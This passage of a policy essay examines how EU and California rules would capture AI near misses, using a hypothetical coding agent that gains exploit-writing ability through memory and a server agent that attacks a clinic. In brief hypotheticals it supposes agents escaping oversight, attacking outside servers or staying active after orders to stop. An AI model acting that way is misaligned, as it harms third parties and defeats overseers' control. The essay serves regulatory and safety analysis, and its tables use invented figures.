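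The code gives several reasons to count a change in the coding agent's memory as a change in the model, though a company might object that the memory belongs to the product. It treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model, asks signatories to consider the software around a model when they assess its risks, and requires them to monitor the model inside their own products. A memory full of hacking techniques fits naturally under a change in affordances or integration.

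The code contains a trigger similar to the nuclear one. A company must list in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and the occurrence of any of them is a ground for an update. The coding agent's maker relied on the agent's inability to write exploits, so its list should have included the discovery that the agent can write them. The successful test at the third stage would then be a ground for an update. The shop's security check could be one too, if the maker noticed it, and the blocked attack would probably count as a near miss. As with the nuclear rule, a vague list would weaken the duty.

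The deadlines are much looser than the eight hours given to a nuclear plant operator. A signatory must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it, and must give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approving it internally. The update includes a log of what changed and why. An official who reads the log would learn about the exploits, but the procedure does not mark the update as urgent.

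Deliberate changes have a stricter rule. If a maker's decision to add memory makes an update necessary, the maker has to complete a full risk assessment and the update before offering the feature to customers. At that point it can consider what the agent might learn but can't yet measure it well, because the memory is still empty. The code partly makes up for this by requiring lighter tests throughout a model's life. Companies choose when to run them, and the code suggests using factors such as elapsed time, computing power or the number of users. For an agent that learns gradually, testing every few weeks would probably work best, since no single change would prompt a test.

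There is also a backstop. For its most capable models on the market, a company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, whether or not it has noticed a problem. Three exceptions weaken this duty:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

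The exception for unchanged capabilities is hard to apply to an agent with memory, because the maker can't know whether the agent's capabilities have changed without testing it again. The exception for upcoming releases could also leave a gap, since the older agent may stay in use and keep learning after its successor is released.

California's law relies more heavily on model releases. Two provisions of *California SB 53* (2025) could reveal a new ability without an incident. One requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large frontier developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Cal OES and everyone else could then read about a dangerous ability that the developer had found before release.

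Learning after release would almost certainly not require another transparency report. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and the coding agent's customers already have it. Each large developer also describes in its own safety framework how it decides when a model has been modified substantially enough to need a new report. A developer could base this decision on measured abilities, and adding memory might then qualify if tests showed a large effect. But it could also count only changes to the weights, which would exclude the agent's notes. The maker would find it much harder to avoid a new report if it retrained the model on what its agents had learned and released the result.

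SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maker might break this rule if it discovered the new ability but kept telling customers that the agent could not write exploits, provided the ability was dangerous enough to bear on catastrophic risk. The rule does not require the maker to correct an old statement that was true when published, so the maker could comply by saying nothing.

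The other provision concerns a developer's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. This duty doesn't depend on a release or an incident. It could well cover the coding agent, because a company that sells a coding agent will very likely use it to write its own software. If an assessment found that the agent could now write exploits and might use them to escape oversight, Cal OES would learn of it before any customer was harmed.

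But the summary covers only catastrophic risks, and only assessments the developer has carried out. The agents the developer's engineers use will also have different memories from its customers' agents, so an ability that arose in a customer's copy might never appear in the internal one. Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need the information, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so the ambulance firm would not learn of the danger unless an official decided to act on it.

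Both the EU's and California's duties fall on the company that develops the model. If the coding agent's maker had built its product on another company's model, it would not have to produce a Model Report or a transparency report. The model's developer would, but the notes that gave the agent its new ability would be on the agent maker's servers, which the developer might have no right to inspect.

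## Would wider definitions produce too many reports, or too few useful ones?

The main argument for a wide definition is that near misses usually outnumber injuries, so an authority that collects both has more to learn from. The larger number of reports is also an argument against it, because someone has to read them all. Both arguments assume that companies would file the required reports, but evidence from hospitals suggests that people often fail to report incidents.

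### How common are near misses?

Wei and Heim cite a hospital study for their figure of 82% harmless incidents, but the study's abstract gives a lower figure. *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI* (Mansouri, Aran and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,290 reports about scans at one large medical centre. About 75% involved no harm, 24% minor or temporary harm, and 0.8% major harm or death. Harmless incidents are still a large majority, but the study covers only incidents that staff chose to report.

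Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. The estimate comes from *Incident Reporting*, Wald and Shojania's review of hospital practice, which gives a range of 3 to 300 and includes errors that did no harm purely by chance. One of the review's two sources for this range is *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small's study of reporting systems outside medicine. That study gives the same range but cites three earlier works for it and presents no count of its own.

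A range that wide does little to help an authority decide how many officials it needs. Some hospitals even report more harm than near misses. *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital* describes a South African hospital where 72.5% of 200 reported incidents were harmful and 9.5% were near misses. The ratio depends heavily on who reports and what they think is worth reporting.

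### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

The number 300 also appears in a theory from 1931. H. W. Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the severe ones in proportion.

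Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the original research and could not find it, and a co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had worked only from earlier editions. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele had previously noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation.

The more important criticism is that frequent minor accidents may have different causes from rare disasters. Manuele describes a plant whose managers refused to replace a failing gas alarm and cut the maintenance staff by a third. The alarm failed, and an employee who had not tested the air died. Counting cut fingers and twisted ankles at that plant would probably have revealed nothing about the alarm.

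*Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) makes the same point with a version of Russian roulette. A revolver has one live round, two blanks and three empty chambers, so deaths, powder burns and harmless clicks occur in the ratio 1:2:3. If someone removes one blank, the number of burns halves but just as many players die. Anyone who measured safety by counting burns would think the game had become much safer.

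The best evidence on the other side comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, analysed 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mines. Mines with more of the less severe incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. The link was weaker for milder incidents, as Heinrich's triangle predicts, although this depended on how the researchers graded severity. The results suggest that a regulator could use counts of lesser incidents to choose which mines to inspect. They do not show that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes, since a badly run mine may have more of both.

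For AI, the criticism applies most strongly to frequent, minor failures. A company whose chatbot often invents legal citations is not necessarily more likely to lose control of an agent. The criticism is much weaker for a near miss that differs from a disaster only in its result. The United and TWA crews of 1974 made the same mistake on the same approach, and the hypothetical server agent's attacks on the clinic in March and April had the same cause. An authority should therefore want reports of particular kinds of failure, because it would learn much less from a total count of AI errors.

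### An illustrative calculation

Suppose AI companies in one country notice 20,000 unusual events a year, ranging from agents that install unrequested software to agents that attack strangers' servers. Only 40 are precursors, meaning that the same failure could cause a disaster in worse circumstances. An official needs four hours to assess each report and works 1,600 hours a year. These numbers are invented, as are the table's results for three possible definitions.

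| What a company must report | Reports | True precursors reported | Share of the 40 found | Share of reports that matter | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that caused harm | 2 | 2 | 5% | 100% | One official for one day |
| Listed behaviours above a set severity | 600 | 28 | 70% | 4.7% | 1.5 officials |
| Events that could have caused harm | 12,000 | 39 | 97.5% | 0.3% | 30 officials |

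The harm-based definition wastes nobody's time, but it misses 38 of the 40 precursors. The behaviour-based definition captures 26 of those, with about 92 hours of extra reading for each. The "could have caused harm" definition captures another 11, but each requires more than 4,000 hours of extra reading, or about two and a half years of one official's work.

The widest definition also does little to separate precursors from other events. An odd event picked at random from the 20,000 has a 0.2% chance of being a precursor. For events that "could have caused harm", the chance is only 0.3%, because almost any odd event could have caused harm somehow.

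Even so, the widest definition might be worth the money. If an official costs $200,000 a year, the 28.5 extra officials cost $5.7 million. SB 53 treats damage of over $1 billion as catastrophic, so the extra staff would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by about 0.6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out the cost to companies of writing the reports, which could easily be more than the authority spends on reading them.

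A bigger problem is that the widest definition would give the authority far fewer useful warnings if its budget did not grow with the number of reports. Three officials could read all 600 reports under the behaviour-based definition in half a year. Under the widest definition they could read only 1,200 of the 12,000, and if they chose at random they would find about four precursors instead of 28.

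Quick screening could prevent this. If the officials spent six minutes on each of the 12,000 reports, they would have time left to read 900 in full. They would do as well as under the behaviour-based definition if those 900 included 28 of the 39 precursors. AI models could do much of the screening cheaply, but they might miss a failure unlike any in earlier reports.

The behaviour-based definition catches 28 of the 40 precursors in this example partly because the example assumes that legislators foresaw most of the ways in which AI systems come close to disaster. If half of next year's 40 precursors were of a kind that nobody had listed, the definition would miss at least 20.

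### What happens when many reports arrive

A broad intake attracts reports outside its main subject. *A 3-year review of MRI safety incidents* covers 4,343 reports from a British company that scanned about 1.3 million patients. Only 15.5% were about MRI safety itself, and most of the rest concerned matters such as booking errors, general health and safety, and abuse. The company still found weaknesses in its procedures and changed them. But it was reviewing reports from its own clinics, which is easier than judging reports from many companies with different products.

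The FDA's medical-device system is far larger, with more than two million reports a year. Spending four hours reading each one would take about 5,000 people, so the agency has to search the database for patterns and choose which reports to examine closely. According to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Without that duty, the agency would probably receive far fewer reports.

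Journalists found that most complaints about the foam in Philips's breathing machines had never reached the FDA, so high volume was not the obvious problem there. An authority can miss a danger because it has too many reports or because a company decides that a fault does not qualify. A wider definition makes the first problem worse, but it may help with the second if it leaves companies less room to argue.

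### Vague thresholds and precise exemptions

Companies can use a vague threshold to avoid reporting, as American carmakers have done. Wei and Heim describe investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers, or said that a problem had nothing to do with safety. One later voluntarily recalled its vehicles for the problems it had disputed.

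A precise rule can fail too. The exemption for encrypted data in American data-breach laws failed when thieves also took the key. But legislators could describe that gap exactly and close it, whereas a regulator may have to argue about what a word like "safety-related" means in every case. As the encryption example shows, an exemption for AI incidents should depend on whether the danger is actually absent. For example, an exemption for tests in a closed environment should end when an agent escapes it.

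Vagueness also discourages reports from people who have nothing to hide. In an American radiology department, 69% of the 363 employees who answered a survey named a high reporting threshold as a barrier to speaking up, according to *Barriers to Safety Event Reporting in an Academic Radiology Department*. Kuzma (2018), in *Study Shows Human Factors Discourage Radiology Staff from Reporting Safety Events*, adds that some were unsure what counted as reportable. An engineer who sees an AI agent behave oddly may hesitate to report it for the same reason.

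Barach and Small point out that broad, ambiguous definitions of danger help organisations discover risks that existing definitions leave out. These definitions suit a voluntary system such as ASRS, but they are a poor basis for a duty backed by fines, because companies can exploit the ambiguity, and even those trying to comply cannot tell what they must report.

### What a report costs its author

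A wide definition can still produce few reports. The Joint Commission on Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations, as the body that accredits American hospitals was then called, invited them to report unexpected deaths and serious injuries "or the risk thereof". The risk included any departure from procedure that, if repeated, would carry a significant chance of a serious outcome, much like the FDA's test for malfunctions. But Wald and Shojania found that in six years the commission collected reports of only 1,152 events from several thousand hospitals and other organisations. Three-quarters of the events were deaths, and none was a near miss.

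An anonymous Australian system for anaesthetists received more reports over a similar period from only 90 hospitals and practices. Deaths made up 2% of its first 2,000 reports, and 44% of the events had a negligible effect on the patient. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Australian hospitals had volunteered and anaesthetists are unusually attentive to safety. Still, a hospital would understandably hesitate to report a near miss to the organisation that accredits it.

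Under-reporting is common elsewhere in medicine. In a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China (*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*), 70.5% had seen a near miss in the previous year, but fewer than a third of those nurses had formally reported one. Even injuries often go unreported. Wald and Shojania cite research suggesting that only 1.5% of the injuries caused by medical care lead to an incident report.

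Barach and Small list litigation, sanctions and bad publicity among the reasons organisations stay silent. Wald and Shojania note that near misses carry little legal risk in medicine. This is presumably because there is no injured patient to sue. An AI company that reports a near miss faces more legal risk because it goes on selling the same model. If the maker of the server agent reports the failed attack in March and the agent injures a patient in April, the March report is evidence that the maker knew of the danger.

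The company's lawyers might therefore advise it to treat the March attack as trivial, or to investigate without writing much down. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that fear of litigation can lead companies to document less. A badly designed duty to report near misses could leave investigators with fewer records after an accident. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's RAISE Act already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reports easier to file.

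Duplicate duties add to the burden of reporting. Wei and Heim report that 22 American federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity incidents by 2023, some of which overlapped. If California, New York, Illinois and the EU each widened their definitions differently, a company might have to analyse the same near miss four times. A common form would help only if the definitions were also close enough for one analysis to satisfy all of them.

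### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise that someone who reports under set conditions will not face certain penalties. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports about AI. There is some evidence of demand for them from a survey that Wei and Heim cite, in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. However, survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

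A safe harbour can protect the company or only the report. Protecting the company means waiving a fine, as the FAA does for pilots who report to NASA. Protecting only the report means that a plaintiff can't use it in court but can still demand the underlying logs and question the engineers. Protecting only the report seems safer for AI, because it removes the penalty for being candid but leaves the company liable for the failure.

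Protection should also depend on what the company does next. If the server agent's maker reports the March attack but leaves the agent running unchanged, the report should not protect the company when the patient falls ill in April. Without this condition, a company could protect itself by reporting every risk and fixing none of them.

Legislators would also have to check how a safe harbour fits with other laws. Many American states protect a hospital's internal reviews from lawsuits, but Wald and Shojania warn that a hospital could lose this protection by sharing an event with an outside body. An AI company that reports to California in confidence faces a similar danger if a court in another state can order it to produce the same document.

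### Severity floors and summaries

A severity floor excludes events below a certain level. Harm is easy to grade after an injury, but for a near miss the authority has to grade the harm that might have happened. SB 53's deception clause bases its floor on potential harm, which makes it hard to apply.

American mining law defines reportable events by facts that people can observe at the time. Yorio and Moore list the events that mines must report even if nobody is hurt, including an unplanned roof fall, a worker trapped for 30 minutes or more, and a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes after discovery. A mine manager doesn't have to estimate how many people the fire might have killed. An equivalent rule for AI could cover any agent that gains administrator access to a system outside its task, or that stays active for more than an hour after an order to stop. Such limits are somewhat arbitrary,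 and a serious event can fall just below them, but two honest engineers would usually agree whether an event had crossed them.

Repeated failures need different treatment, because thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether to count these repetitions as one incident or many. Under summary reporting, a company would describe the first case in full and then send regular totals. An authority could learn, for example, that a filter had blocked 4,000 attempted break-ins in a month, up from 50, without receiving 4,000 reports.

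Summary reporting can keep problems out of public view, as it did at the FDA. For about 20 years the agency let some manufacturers summarise well-known problems in reports that did not appear in its public database. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into a hidden database. The FDA ended that programme in 2019. A newer one publishes the summaries, still requires separate reports of deaths and serious injuries, and generally excludes new types of device for their first two years. An equivalent exclusion for AI would require a full report whenever a model fails in a new way or gains a new ability.

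### One wide duty or two channels?

A legislature could adopt one broad definition and make all reporting under it mandatory, or it could mandate a narrower set of reports and add a voluntary channel for other near misses and hazards. Barach and Small concluded from other industries that both mandatory and voluntary reporting are necessary. For AI, the harder question is how narrow the mandatory duty can safely be.

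The answer depends partly on what share of incidents people report voluntarily, which varies greatly. *Magnetic resonance imaging incidents are severely underreported* found that staff at 13 Swedish MRI units had formally reported only 38% of incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which airlines and pilots report voluntarily. Bird strikes are easy to recognise and rarely anyone's fault, whereas AI near misses are probably more like the MRI incidents.

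The next table applies both rates to the invented figures above. The assumptions are that companies file every required report and that the authority reads them all.

| Arrangement | Precursors found if people file 38% of voluntary reports | Precursors found if they file 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based duty with a wide voluntary channel | 16 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Behaviour-based duty with a wide voluntary channel | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
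| Single wide duty | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

A harm-based duty relies almost entirely on voluntary reports to find precursors. A behaviour-based duty still works fairly well when few people report voluntarily, and it needs about the same number of officials, roughly 12 at the lower rate and 27 at the higher. A single wide duty finds the most precursors if full compliance is assumed. If companies filed less than about four-fifths of the reports they owed under the wide duty, it would find fewer than the behaviour-based duty with a weak voluntary channel. Companies would probably comply less with the wide duty, because "could have caused harm" is as open to dispute as "safety defect" was for the carmakers.

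A voluntary channel can also collect reports from people who are not covered by a company's duty to report. In one hospital study described by Wald and Shojania, researchers interviewed doctors about injuries caused by treatment and compared the answers with the hospital's incident reports. Of 168 events, only one appeared in both. Writing about AI, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A voluntary channel open to customers and outside researchers could therefore bring in warnings about problems that the developer's systems had missed.

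But voluntary reporting takes continuing effort. In another study that Wald and Shojania describe, junior doctors reported more events when someone prompted them every day, but reporting fell quickly once the prompting stopped. A channel can also fail because employers decline to join, as the railway scheme showed. An AI channel should therefore accept reports directly from employees, and protect those employees from retaliation, whether or not their company takes part.

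The two channels could also undermine each other if companies may choose between them. A developer that is unsure whether an event is reportable has a reason to report it confidentially to the voluntary channel and say nothing to the regulator. The law would need to state that a voluntary report does not replace a mandatory one. If the authority later decided that an event had been reportable, the law could also waive the late-filing penalty for a company that had sent a full account to the voluntary channel on time. Companies would then have a reason to report doubtful events promptly, and the authority would ultimately decide which channel each event belonged in.
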